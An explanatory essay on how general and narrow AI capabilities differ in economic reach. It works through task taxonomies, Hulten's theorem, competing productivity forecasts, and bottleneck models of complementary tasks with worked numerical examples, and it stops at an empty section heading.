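# General and narrow capabilities: how they differ in economic and social influence

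## What makes a capability general or narrow

Stockfish, a chess program, can beat every human player but can only play chess. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can draft letters, summarise contracts, write software and explain tax forms, though a good specialist still does many of these jobs better. AI researchers call the chess program's capability narrow and the language model's general. Economists have long studied a similar difference among technologies, asking why electricity changed nearly every trade while equally ingenious inventions changed only their own. A common answer is that a capability matters mainly when it is used in many other activities. That answer combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

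### Tasks, and how to count them

A capability is what a person, machine or organisation can reliably do. A description of a capability lists the tasks it covers and includes some measure of how well they are done. A task is a piece of work that produces a result, such as a repaired pump or a reconciled account. Economists now treat jobs as bundles of tasks because new machines rarely take over a whole occupation. For example, an airport kiosk prints boarding passes, and the airline agent who used to print them spends more time rebooking people who missed a connection. *Tasks at Work* (2026) contrasts this approach with earlier research on wage inequality, in which economists assumed that every technology made some group of workers or machines more productive. That assumption makes it hard to account for machines that take over tasks people used to do.

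The usual catalogue of tasks in the United States is O\*NET, which the Department of Labor maintains. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks in it across 1,016 occupations, including 17 for software developers.

A narrow capability is competence in one kind of task, perhaps far above human level, while a general capability is competence across many unlike tasks. The difference is one of degree, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade from 0 to 5 in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At level 1, a system has mastered one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer the skill to a closely related task. Level 2 covers a family of similar tasks, such as board games. Level 3 covers domains that require different abilities, such as language and logic, level 4 covers most human cognitive work, and level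 5 covers all of it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead grades systems by how far a new task can differ from the ones their builders prepared for before the system fails.

These scales mostly leave out jobs that require physical skill, such as bricklaying and nursing. "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), treats physical skill as adding to generality but not necessary for it. A system can therefore count as general even if it cannot change a bandage, which is a large omission for anyone interested in whole economies.

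There is also no natural unit for counting tasks. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) raises the question of whether a use case is something as wide as social media or as small as translation. Measuring generality by money instead gives odd results. The paper cites a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined artificial general intelligence in financial terms. By that standard, Aladdin, the investment firm BlackRock's trading software, would be far more "general" than a language model. The paper leans towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to do, but acknowledges that this is still not rigorous.

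AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, shows that whether a system is classed as narrow or general can depend on how its tasks are counted. Morris and colleagues rate it as narrow because it performs a single task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, class the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other problems, including predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. The ratings differ partly because they cover different versions of the program, and partly because those problems could be seen as several tasks or as variations on one. The problems are closely related, so "narrow" seems the better word if generality means competence across *unlike* tasks, but a biologist could reasonably object. *Measuring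 Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a sequel to the Levels of AGI work, avoids the problem of counting tasks by starting from a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities, but somebody then has to show which abilities matter for which paid work.

### Breadth, performance and reach

People often confuse three properties of a capability. Breadth, or generality, is the number of different kinds of tasks a system can do. Performance is how well it does them. Morris and colleagues measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so "competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. Reach is how many other activities use what the capability produces. Breadth and performance are properties of the system, while reach depends on outside conditions such as what people need and what the law allows.

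Stockfish has the highest possible performance, almost no breadth and little reach. Its output is chess moves, and few activities apart from playing, teaching and broadcasting chess have any use for a chess move. (The engineering behind a game-playing program may travel much further than the moves do. That is a different route to influence, through later inventions.)

AlphaFold is also superhuman at one kind of task and is hardly broader than a chess program, but its influence is wider. The difference must come from demand for its output, since people in drug research and other fields were already doing work that uses protein shapes.

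Language models can do many kinds of tasks, but not equally well. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers grade the answers of 41 models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. The workers judged 60 percent of the answers usable without edits, 49.7 percent at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent better than an average worker's. When a task takes a person ten times as long, the share of usable answers drops by only about 6.6 percentage points. Whole projects are harder. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI agent's work on real freelance commissions, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement, with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent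 of projects, while the best result less than a year earlier was 2.5 percent. A general model can also excel in a specialized field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

Language models are widely used and could be used more widely. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Wan and colleagues simulated workers doing their jobs with a chatbot and estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47 percent of US occupations. For 79 percent of the tasks with large predicted savings, however, Anthropic's usage statistics show little use of its Claude models. Some of those workers may use a competitor's model, and the savings come from a simulation, so the size of the gap between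 potential and actual use is uncertain, though its existence is much less so. Wan and colleagues also found that, apart from things a chatbot cannot do at all, such as physical work, privacy constraints and proprietary systems were the main limits on the simulated workers' time savings.

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can do most office work well, and the government forbids anyone to deploy it. Morris and colleagues would still rate it as highly general, because their scale deliberately measures potential and leaves out deployment. They argue that requiring deployment would mix legal and social obstacles into a technical measurement. Their approach is sensible for grading a system but poor for predicting its effects, since the forbidden system has great breadth but almost no reach. A milder version of this happens at many product launches. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited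 set of organisations and planned to open it to all paying subscribers over the following days, which would greatly increase the model's reach without changing its skills.

### Influence, and some economics for tracing it

Influence here means a capability's effects on four things: output, meaning the goods and services an economy produces; wages and jobs; institutions such as courts, schools and ministries; and who gets their way when people disagree. A capability can have one of these effects without the others. A machine that does a clerk's work at the clerk's old cost changes jobs but adds almost nothing to output, and a better missile may shift the balance of power between two countries without changing their economies. Forecasts of AI's effect on output alone differ widely. Wan and colleagues compare economist Daron Acemoglu's prediction of a total gain of 0.9 to 1.6 percent of GDP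 over a decade with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could enable growth of 10 to 20 percent *a year*.

Five economic terms help to trace such effects, and a bakery can illustrate some of them. Suppose ten workers with ten ovens bake 1,000 loaves a day. The bakery's production function gives the number of loaves it can bake with any number of workers and ovens. If eleven workers with eleven ovens bake 1,100 loaves, the bakery has grown but has not become better at baking. If the original ten workers and ten ovens produce 1,100, then total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, has risen by 10 percent. It is economists' usual measure of technical progress.

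The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. If the bakery takes in $1,000 a day after paying for flour and spends $600 of that on wages, the labour share is 60 percent. If better ovens then raise those takings to $1,200 and wages to $660, the workers earn more than before, but the labour share falls to 55 percent.

Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other worth more, as with bakers and ovens. They are substitutes when one can stand in for the other, as gas ovens can for electric ones. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give an example with small numbers. A worker scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and the job needs both. They combine the scores with the harmonic mean, which punishes imbalance:

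2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

Raising the coding score tenfold, to 90, increases the result only to 1.98, while raising the writing score from 1 to 2 increases it to 3.27. Writing is a necessary step, so poor writing limits the worker's overall performance. If coding were a perfect substitute for writing, a plain average would be the right formula, and the same increase in coding would raise the worker's score from 5 to 45.5.

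The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If coding becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to writing and firms respond by using about 5 percent more coding relative to writing, the elasticity is about one half, the value implied by the harmonic mean above. For a plain average, it is infinite. When the elasticity is below one, a shortage of either input limits the overall result, and an input that gets cheaper ends up with a smaller share of total spending.

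### Four premises

The claim that a capability matters mainly when it feeds into many other activities rests on four premises:

1. An improvement counts in proportion to the activity it touches.
2. Because activities are complements, covering many is worth more than the sum of covering each.
3. Wide use attracts further invention.
4. Influence over work, institutions and power follows from economic breadth.

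Premise 1 is nearly a matter of arithmetic. Halving the cost of a task that makes up 2 percent of an economy's costs saves the economy 1 percent, while halving the cost of one that makes up 40 percent saves 20 percent. But an activity's size may be a poor predictor of where AI revenue appears first. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present *GDPx*, a benchmark of hard professional work on which the best model scores 12 percent. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can put the strongest systems to very profitable use, and they think it is a mistake to weight a general test of AI by each sector's share of GDP. This does not refute premise 1, because revenue for AI companies and savings for the economy are different quantities, but it makes the premise less useful for short-run prediction.

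The harmonic mean illustrates premise 2. If two tasks are each at level 1, output is 1. Doubling either task alone raises output to 1.33, so the two separate gains add up to two thirds. Doubling both raises output to 2, a gain of 1. But one system doesn't have to do both tasks. In the example from Imas and colleagues, a coder (9 in coding, 1 in writing) and a writer (1 in coding, 9 in writing) each reach only 1.8 alone but 5 as a team, while a lone generalist with 4 in both skills reaches 4. Premise 2 could therefore be true without giving any reason to prefer a general system to a collection of narrow ones.

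Premise 3 comes from the study of general-purpose technologies, which are widely used, keep improving and lead to further inventions where people use them. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that the greatest effect of such technologies often comes from these secondary inventions. If so, counting the hours that AI saves today would miss most of its effect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel caution that generality alone is not enough to change a society, because the technology must also spread, improve and lead to other inventions. Their caution applies well to the forbidden office system.

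Premise 4 is the most doubtful of the four, and a great deal depends on it. The other three concern output. All of them could be true and nothing would follow about wages, courts or armies until somebody supplied the connection. It could fail because broad capability arrives and little else changes. Imas and colleagues suggest that this describes the present: AI systems rival people in many domains but are still poor at coordinating with one another, so firms look much as they did. (This is an interpretation drawn from a theoretical model, and they do not offer it as a forecast.)

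A capability with no economic breadth could also turn out to have great influence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a narrow capability, useful only for improving AI algorithms, from a broad one that raises economic output. In the model, whether algorithmic progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on the sum of two effects: how strongly today's algorithms help to improve the next ones directly, and how strongly they do so through the narrow capability. The broad capability is not part of this sum, so AI research could speed up for some time while national output barely moved. It is plausible that whoever owned the best algorithms would gain power in the meantime, but that conclusion requires a further assumption, more about politics than algorithms.

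## How much of the economy a capability touches

Premise 1 is that an improvement matters in proportion to how much economic activity it affects. Economists call the exact version of this idea Hulten's theorem, and the best-known forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use it.

### Hulten's theorem

Industries buy from one another, which makes it hard to add up their productivity gains. A better way of making steel helps the steelworks, but it also helps the car makers who buy the steel. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that a weighted sum gives the right total for small improvements. Each activity's weight is its sales divided by GDP:

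gain for the whole economy = sum over all activities of (sales ÷ GDP) × (productivity gain in that activity)

The proof assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and fixed total supplies of labour and capital.

The weights add up to more than one whenever firms buy inputs from each other. Suppose an economy consists of a farm, a mill and a bakery. The farm sells $20 of wheat to the mill, the mill sells $40 of flour to the bakery, and the bakery sells $100 of bread to households. GDP is $100 because it counts only the bread, so the three weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, which add up to 1.6. If each firm gets 1 percent more output from the same inputs, households get about 1.6 percent more bread, because the mill has more wheat and gets more flour from each pound of it, and the bakery has more flour and gets more bread from each pound of it.

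The mill's value added, meaning its sales minus what it pays other firms, is only $20. But if it gets 10 percent more flour from the same wheat and workers, the extra flour is worth $4. That is 4 percent of GDP, twice the gain we would calculate if we weighted the mill by its value added. Likewise, the weight of a supplier to many industries includes its sales to all of them, even if it sells nothing to households. Reach therefore enters the formula through how much customers spend, not how many there are, so an input that every industry uses but spends little on gets a small weight.

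David Baqaee, an economist at UCLA, explains in an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021) why sales are the right weight. In a competitive market, what a firm spends on an input reflects how much its output depends on that input. Competition also puts workers and machines where they are most useful, so moving a few changes total output very little. A forecaster can then ignore supply chain details and look only at sales.

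Now compare two AI systems. One raises productivity by 50 percent in a single activity with sales of 1 percent of GDP, and the other raises it by only 5 percent, but across activities with sales of 40 percent of GDP:

- narrow system: 0.01 × 50% = 0.5%
- broad system: 0.40 × 5% = 2%

The broad system adds four times as much, although its effect on any one activity is a tenth as large. To match it, the narrow system would have to triple productivity in its field, and the formula is unreliable for changes that large. It could also work in a bigger field, since a 50 percent gain in an activity with sales of 4 percent of GDP would also add 2 percent. The theorem does not include the number of tasks a system can do. It supports premise 1 as a claim about the size of activities, and a general system has an advantage only because it is likely to affect more of them.

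### Two forecasts from one formula

To apply the theorem to AI, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, replaces industries with tasks. The gain in total factor productivity is then the share of GDP in the tasks AI affects, times the average saving on those tasks. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula, which they took from a 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper, and arrive at a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets readers try their own numbers, sets out the inputs side by side:

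| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

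The formula includes the labour share because the experiments measured savings in workers' time, and labour is only part of what a task costs.

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of GDP that AI touches, which is 4.6 percent for Acemoglu and 30 percent for Aghion and Bunel. Multiplying the other two gives the saving on each task it touches, which is about 14 percent for Acemoglu and 23 percent for Aghion and Bunel. The forecasts disagree mostly about the share, which differs by a factor of 6.5, while the saving differs by a factor of only 1.6.

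The estimate is 20 or 60 percent depending on how researchers judge whether AI could help with a task. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of whether language models could significantly reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study based on the abilities a job requires, which gives about 60 percent for the United States. That figure is a share of tasks, not of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two shares are similar.

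The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, software that interprets images. At the prices of the time, US firms would have profited from using it in 23 percent of the tasks where it could work. Aghion and Bunel object that this figure doesn't account for AI getting cheaper over a decade. They calculate that the share would rise to about half if computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if costs fall by 50 percent a year. They also note that language models may spread faster than computer vision. Their objection to holding costs fixed seems right, whether or not their own estimates hold.

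To estimate the saving in labour costs, Acemoglu averaged the results of an experiment on writing and a study of customer service. He left out an experiment in which programmers worked 55.8 percent faster because it tested too narrow a task, but Aghion and Bunel included it. They estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, depending on whether every input takes its lowest or highest plausible value. That range is so wide that their central estimate of 0.68 deserves little confidence.

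Both papers leave out some effects. Aghion and Bunel exclude AI's help in producing new ideas, which would raise the total, and the risk that a few large firms will keep rivals out of the AI industry, which would lower it. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) notes that Acemoglu expects AI to take over easy-to-learn tasks first, so the savings should shrink as it moves on to harder ones.

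### Which inputs have moved

Both forecasts rest on experiments published by 2023 with the models of that period. The saving per task has probably changed most since then. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of thirteen language models or no AI. They did realistic assignments lasting about 25 minutes, such as revising a financial report, and earned a bonus for good work. Access to any model raised their base earnings per minute by 81 percent, and each further year of model progress cut the time per task by 8 percent. If that pace lasted ten years, a task would take 43 percent of its original time (0.92 to the tenth power). Merali put these results into Acemoglu's framework and got a productivity gain of about 20 percent over a decade, thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

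This number may be too high. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 a minute on tasks with several steps and outside tools, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants had only a basic chatbot, however, so the experiment may understate what newer systems can do with tools. Better models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not hand in better work, perhaps because they stopped once it was good enough. Speeding up a task also may not change a job very much. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* cites Danish administrative records in which chatbot adoption had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours. Those records do not measure productivity directly, but they are a reason not to assume that savings in an experiment will carry over fully to an economy.

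The estimate that AI could help with 20 percent of tasks now looks too low. Wan and colleagues estimated that AI could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47 percent of occupations. If all occupations counted equally, those tasks alone would make up at least 23.5 percent of all tasks.

It is much harder to predict how many of those tasks people will actually hand to AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks in the "modest" scenario, 12 percent in the "substantial" one and nearly a third in the "extreme" one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). GDP in 2030 is then 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without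 AI. Korinek and colleagues place Acemoglu's estimate near the modest scenario and Aghion and Bunel's near the substantial one.

These GDP figures exceed the gains in total factor productivity (0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent), partly because firms also invest in more capital. But the scenarios differ in the same way the 2024 papers did. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the share of tasks done with AI rises more than sevenfold, while the cost saving per task only about doubles, from 26 to 55 percent.

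In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Much of the dispute would therefore remain even if experts knew exactly how good the models of 2030 will be.

### Where the theorem fails

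The main point of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) is that Hulten's theorem is only a first approximation, because it treats each activity's share of sales as fixed and large changes move those shares. The paper introduces this point by comparing Walmart with the US electricity industry. Each has sales of about 4 percent of GDP, so the theorem implies that an equal setback to either would do equal damage. That is hard to believe, because people could shop elsewhere if Walmart closed some of its stores, but a factory that lost half its electricity could not replace it with something else.

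They show how much this matters with the oil crises of the 1970s. In 1972 the world spent 1.8 percent of its GDP on crude oil. Producers then restricted supply, and by 1979, with prices several times higher, the share had risen to 7.6 percent. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13 percent below its trend. With the original share as the weight, the loss in world output is

1.8% × 13% = 0.23%

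but the average of the shares before and after gives

½ × (1.8% + 7.6%) × 13% = 0.61%

The loss is almost three times as large because each missing barrel mattered more than the one before it. The 13 percent figure is a rough estimate, but the ratio does not depend on it. In their model of the US economy, oil and gas has about the same sales as retail trade, but a large negative shock to oil and gas does much more damage than one to retail trade.

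The direction of the error depends on the elasticity of substitution. When activities are complements, with an elasticity below one, losses are larger and gains are smaller than Hulten's theorem predicts. When they are substitutes, losses are smaller and gains are larger. This can happen among rival firms in one industry, where a shop that becomes more efficient takes its competitors' customers and its share grows. The formula is exact for large changes only if shares stay constant, which requires an elasticity of exactly one.

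AI forecasts are mostly about gains, so the usual risk is overestimating them. Suppose an activity takes 40 percent of all spending and AI halves its cost while other costs stay the same. With an elasticity of one half, the value Korinek and colleagues assume between tasks, the activity's share falls to about 32 percent, and the next halving is worth less. Something similar has happened in the US economy, where industries that improved quickly came to take a smaller share of spending and slow ones a larger share. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that total factor productivity grew by 68 percent between 1948 and 2014, but would have grown by about 87 percent if every industry had kept its 1948 weight.

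This objection hardly matters for small forecasts like the gain of 0.66 percent over ten years in Acemoglu's paper, which is small enough for a first approximation to work. It matters little even in the extreme scenario, where, according to the MIT Stone Center, multiplying the inputs gives a productivity gain of 14.4 percent and the full model gives 13.4 percent. A forecast like Merali's 20 percent needs more care. Economists can deal with the problem by updating the weights every year, but only after the fact, because nobody knows what the future shares will be.

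The theorem also depends on competitive prices. If a firm charges far more than its costs, its customers' spending no longer shows how much their output depends on what it sells. Moving workers and equipment between firms can then raise or lower total output even when no technology improves. Baqaee reports that such reallocation accounted for about half of US productivity growth between 1997 and 2014. This is a serious problem for applying the theorem to AI because a few large firms dominate the supply of data and computing power, as Aghion and Bunel point out.

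### What the extra output is for

Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that nearly all economic studies of AI, including Anthropic's scenarios, examine how much more people could produce, and few address what the extra output would be for. She argues that economic value comes from meeting human needs, so once a technology has solved a problem, the solution gets cheap and growth comes from solving other problems. An hour of good reading light took about three hours of work to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of UK GDP and printing 0.5 percent, and Coyle calls both technologies fundamental but no longer drivers of growth. By this reasoning, AI's share should eventually fall too, with more of the economy's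 value coming from human relationships and trust.

The falling share is compatible with Hulten's theorem, and Baqaee and Farhi's analysis predicts it for complements. Electricity's 2 percent share is roughly the right weight for estimating how much the next small improvement in generating it would add to the economy. But it is a poor guide to what electricity has contributed since the 1880s, because each earlier improvement should be weighted by electricity's share at the time. A small share today is therefore weak evidence that a technology has contributed little. Today's share is an even worse guide to what a long blackout would cost.

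Coyle's question about purpose is harder to answer. The formula partly accounts for demand, because prices reflect what people want, but the forecasts start from a list of existing tasks and estimate how much cheaper AI will make them. Someone making such a forecast in 1450 would have started from the roughly 50,000 manuscripts that Europe's scribes copied each year and estimated the savings from printing them. The estimate would have missed the millions of books a year that printers were producing within 50 years, and the many new readers who wanted them. It could also have been too high if people had wanted only the same 50,000 books.

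Even a perfect forecast of GDP would miss some benefits of AI. The formula from Korinek and colleagues gives zero weight to what people do with AI at home, most of which falls outside GDP. For example, a person may gain a good deal from using a free chatbot to understand a diagnosis or plan a garden.

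## Why one missing step limits the rest

Under Hulten's theorem, improving ten activities is worth the sum of the gains from improving each one separately. Premise 2 is that improving all ten is worth more than that sum, because activities are complements. The argument for this premise starts from production processes in which every step is necessary.

### Ten steps and one mistake

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal, an O-ring, so brittle that it leaked. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the accident partly inspired economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which output depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together.

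Suppose a factory makes a device in ten steps. Workers get each step right 90 percent of the time, and a mistake at any step ruins the device. The share of devices that work is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 percent. A machine that does one step perfectly raises the share to 39 percent. If machines do nine steps perfectly, the share is 90 percent, and a perfect machine for the tenth raises it to 100. The first machine adds 4 percentage points and the last adds 10, although each does its step equally well. If workers get the tenth step right only half the time, half the devices will still fail even with perfect machines at the other nine steps.

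Nine perfect steps cannot make up for a bad one because no step can be better than perfect. Quantity has no such limit, since a machine may do a thousand times as much of a task as a person. If output were the quantities of all tasks multiplied together, a thousandfold increase in one could make up for a shortage of any other. Economists therefore need a formula with an elasticity of substitution below one to describe necessary steps that differ in quantity.

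### Unlimited output of some tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the standard one, the constant-elasticity function:

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, a₁ and a₂ are weights for their importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is one half, the formula simplifies to

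1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …

This is a weighted version of the harmonic mean from the coding and writing example. Suppose a report takes an hour to draft and an hour to check. Instant drafting cuts the total from two hours to one, and no further improvement in drafting can reduce it further.

Now suppose machines can do some of the tasks in unlimited amounts. The terms for those tasks fall to zero and the others stay as they were. In a competitive economy, the share of income that a group of tasks earns, s, equals its share of the sum. The sum therefore shrinks to 1 − s of its old size, and output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For any elasticity below one, the same reasoning gives

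new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table applies the formula to several shares and elasticities.

| Share of income, s | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With an elasticity of one half, infinite software would therefore make the country just 2 percent richer, as Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out. The calculation covers only what software does now and leaves out any inventions that free software would lead to, so it tests premise 2 without premise 3. The history of computing fits it fairly well. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its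 owner is not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. (Jones adds that weak links could bring harm sooner than benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one.)

The formula supports premise 2. With an elasticity of one half and two groups of tasks that each earn 45 percent of income, unlimited output of either group raises total output by 82 percent. Unlimited output of both groups raises it by 900 percent, far more than the 164 percent from adding the two separate gains. Each further task is worth more than the last because fewer tasks remain to hold output back.

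This effect is much weaker if the machines are only somewhat better than people. Suppose they double the output of each task they cover. Covering the first tenth of the economy then adds 5 percent to output, and covering the last tenth adds 18 percent of the original level, only three or four times as much. The huge numbers at the bottom of the table apply only if machines cover nearly every task and can do those tasks almost without limit.

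The formula understates the gains in another respect, because it assumes that nobody changes jobs. Suppose 100 workers are split evenly between drafting and checking, the two tasks matter equally, and the elasticity is one half. Unlimited drafting by machines doubles output. If the 50 drafters then become equally good checkers, checking doubles and output doubles again, to four times its original level. Jones and Tonetti's formula for concentrating labour on fewer tasks implies that, if people did all the work to begin with, such moves multiply output by a further 1/(1 − s). Covering 90 percent of tasks would then raise output a hundredfold instead of tenfold, while infinite software would add about 4 percent instead of 2. These are upper limits, because a programmer needs time to become a good electrician and some people never will.

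### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same formula to estimate how much past growth came from extending machines to more tasks. They suppose machines had kept improving at their actual pace after 1950 but had never taken over any task that people still did in that year. In this scenario, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity in US private business between 1950 and 2023 disappears, and productivity grows by about 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent.

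A firm hands a task to machines when they become as cheap as people, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because machines improve faster than people do, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year. This lead matters in proportion to capital's share of income, which averaged 35 percent:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share × machines' lead)

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + (0.35 × 3.6%)

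The baseline is people's own improvement at their tasks plus any other source of progress. In the frozen economy, machines do the same tasks ever more cheaply, so people spend a shrinking part of their income on those tasks. By 2023 capital's share is close to zero instead of 42 percent, and faster machines add almost nothing to growth. On this estimate, most of the growth required machines to take on new tasks.

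The estimate depends on knowing which tasks machines had taken over, and no statistical agency records that. Jones and Tonetti considered having research assistants search the historical literature but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could do in principle, and then to judge whether machines did each task in a given year. For partly automated tasks, it gave a percentage. The average estimate for private business rises from 33 percent of tasks automated in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In a draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

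The 87 percent figure is therefore fragile. If tasks moved to machines at half the rate that ChatGPT's answers imply, the method shows only that machines improved at least 0.1 points a year faster than people. With a lead of only 0.1 points, freezing automation would have reduced productivity growth very little. The loss also depends on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3, but the loss is 57 percent at 0.1 and 134 percent at 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. A higher elasticity gives a larger loss because the method then infers a larger lead for machines. Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines would have improved just as fast in the frozen economy, although inventors would surely have worked on different things. The accounting illustrates how coverage could have driven growth, but it is weak evidence of how much it did.

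### Two projections

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation helps people produce new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. Their slow projection assumes that machines keep the lead of 3.6 points a year that they have had in private business. Growth then rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at constant growth. Jones raised that figure to 15 percent in his slides from May 2026.

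The fast projection assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, or 13 percent in the newer slides. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the date is best read as the point where the model stops being useful.

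Both projections use an elasticity of 0.3. They differ so much because machines improve, and so take over tasks, at different speeds. In the slow projection, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3 percent to people forever, because people still do many other tasks during that time.

The tasks left to people matter a great deal in the long run. If machines did 95 percent of tasks without limit and people always did the other 5 percent, output would rise about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. After that, it could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5 percent a year, a number they chose by introspection. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, had earlier described growth as limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *Bridging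 Distant Ideas* (2026), which is about AI's effect on research, describes a less restrictive model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

### More code, but not more software

Software firms allow a more direct test, because AI has sped up writing code much more than the steps that follow it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering teams' work. The records cover about 300 million events, including code changes, project updates and meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared how work changed at firms that had adopted the tools with how it changed over the same period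 at firms that had not.

After firms adopted coding agents, which can carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, engineers added 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more code changes for review. Older assistants that only suggest code had smaller effects, most of them statistically insignificant. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and larger projects that teams completed. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, in case teams were completing fewer but larger tasks, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

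Finished software can increase less than code even without a bottleneck. If writing code were 40 percent of the work of making software, 30 percent more code would raise output by only about 11 percent even with an elasticity of one, so Premise 1 alone could explain the smaller increase. Code review, in which colleagues check a change before it becomes part of the product, provides stronger evidence of a bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Faster coding had slowed the next step, an effect the simple formula leaves out because it holds the other tasks fixed.

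*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that gains shrink between writing code and releasing software. It estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not. People have limited hours to spend on apps, so a firm that solved its review problem might then run short of users.

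### How low is the elasticity?

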